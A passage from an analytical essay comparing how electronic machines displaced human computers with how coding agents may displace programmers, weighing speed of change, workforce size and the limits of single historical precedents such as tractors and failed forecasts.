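The two changes differ greatly in size and probably in speed. The table's dates for the machines' progress in calculation come from a Christian Science Monitor review of Grier's history, and its timings for ENIAC come from Weik.

| | Human computers | Programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 450 in the largest group, in 1940 | About 1.8 million in the United States in 2024, with developers |
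| Machines on sale | IBM 701, 1952 | Claude Code, 2025 |
| Machines do most of the work | By the 1960s | By May 2026 at Anthropic, but not in the industry as a whole |
| Time saved on one job | 20 hours cut to 30 seconds | A morning cut to a minute, by Bonneville's account |

ENIAC calculated a single trajectory about 2,400 times faster, while Bonneville's example is a speedup of about 240 times if his morning lasted four hours. ENIAC was worth setting up only for large or repeated jobs, so people kept doing the small calculations for years afterwards. A coding agent needs only a sentence or two of instructions, so it takes over small jobs first and struggles most with the largest systems. Programmers therefore can't expect small jobs to last as they did for human computers.

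Agents have also improved suddenly. In February 2026 Willison quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Electronic computers needed about fifteen to twenty years after ENIAC to take over nearly all calculation. When a change is slow, employers can shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave. This was easy with telephone operators, many of whom left every year. Shrinking an occupation this way is much harder if the change takes only a few years.

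Companies may adopt agents more slowly than agents improve. Cherny compares agents to the tractor, which by his account took about seventy years to outnumber horses on American farms. Early tractors were expensive, farmers needed training to use them, and they worked for only some crops. He thinks the same obstacles exist now but will pass much faster. Levie predicts a decade of work before companies' systems are ready for agents.

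A slow change can also be hard on workers. O'Reilly cites James Bessen's study of the early nineteenth-century textile mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, where new workers took about as long to reach full pay as apprentice craftsmen had, because running the machines was a skill too. Wages stayed flat or low for most of the first fifty years of the Industrial Revolution, partly because owners kept the gains and partly because people took decades to learn to use the machines well. O'Reilly uses this history to encourage companies to train people. But fifty years is longer than most careers, so even if he is right about programming in the long run, many of today's programmers could do badly.

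Programmers would also find it harder to move up because there are far more of them than there were human computers. Six women could move into programming in 1945 because the field had no workforce yet. The United States now has about 4,000 times as many programmers and developers as there were people in the largest group of human computers. If machines take over most of programmers' current tasks, the next occupation will need openings for at least hundreds of thousands of people.

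### What one precedent can support

Bonneville chose "computer" because the word changed meaning. Someone who chose "weaver" could have written an equally good essay with the opposite conclusion. gkorpal asked Google's Gemini for professions similar to the human computer's, "especially the kind of pivots that worked". Gemini listed four occupations that had evolved into others, such as Linotype operator into designer of typography and screens. Its table pairs occupations rather than tracking people, so it can't show how many Linotype operators became designers. Cherny's tractor has a similar problem as a precedent, since it mostly replaced horses.

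A long run of failed forecasts looks like stronger evidence. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* includes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would, within twenty years, do any work a man can do. In 1982 Japan began spending about ¥57 billion on computers that would reason and understand something close to ordinary language, with little commercial success. On 4 September 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv called programming "a profession with no future". Ezra Ben-Kochav, a specialist it interviewed, said that new tools needed much less professional knowledge, and that American students were turning away from computer science because demand was shrinking. Decades of growth followed. The academic who posted the clipping found it striking because student numbers are falling in his own department.

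But human computers had a similar record in 1940. The Arithmometer, the Comptometer, Hollerith's punched cards and the differential analyser already existed, and employers were hiring more computers than ever. A sceptic could have concluded that no machine would end the job, but by the 1960s machines did nearly all the calculation. Bonneville's precedent is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks programmers are safe because earlier tools created more of them. But a single case can't show how likely programmers are to meet the same end.

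Estimating how likely programmers are to follow human computers would require counting what happened to many occupations. Bessen's finding that automation largely eliminated only one occupation, the elevator operator, is a start but leaves out those that shrank without vanishing. Also, unlike coding agents, nearly all the machines in his study left people to plan the work.
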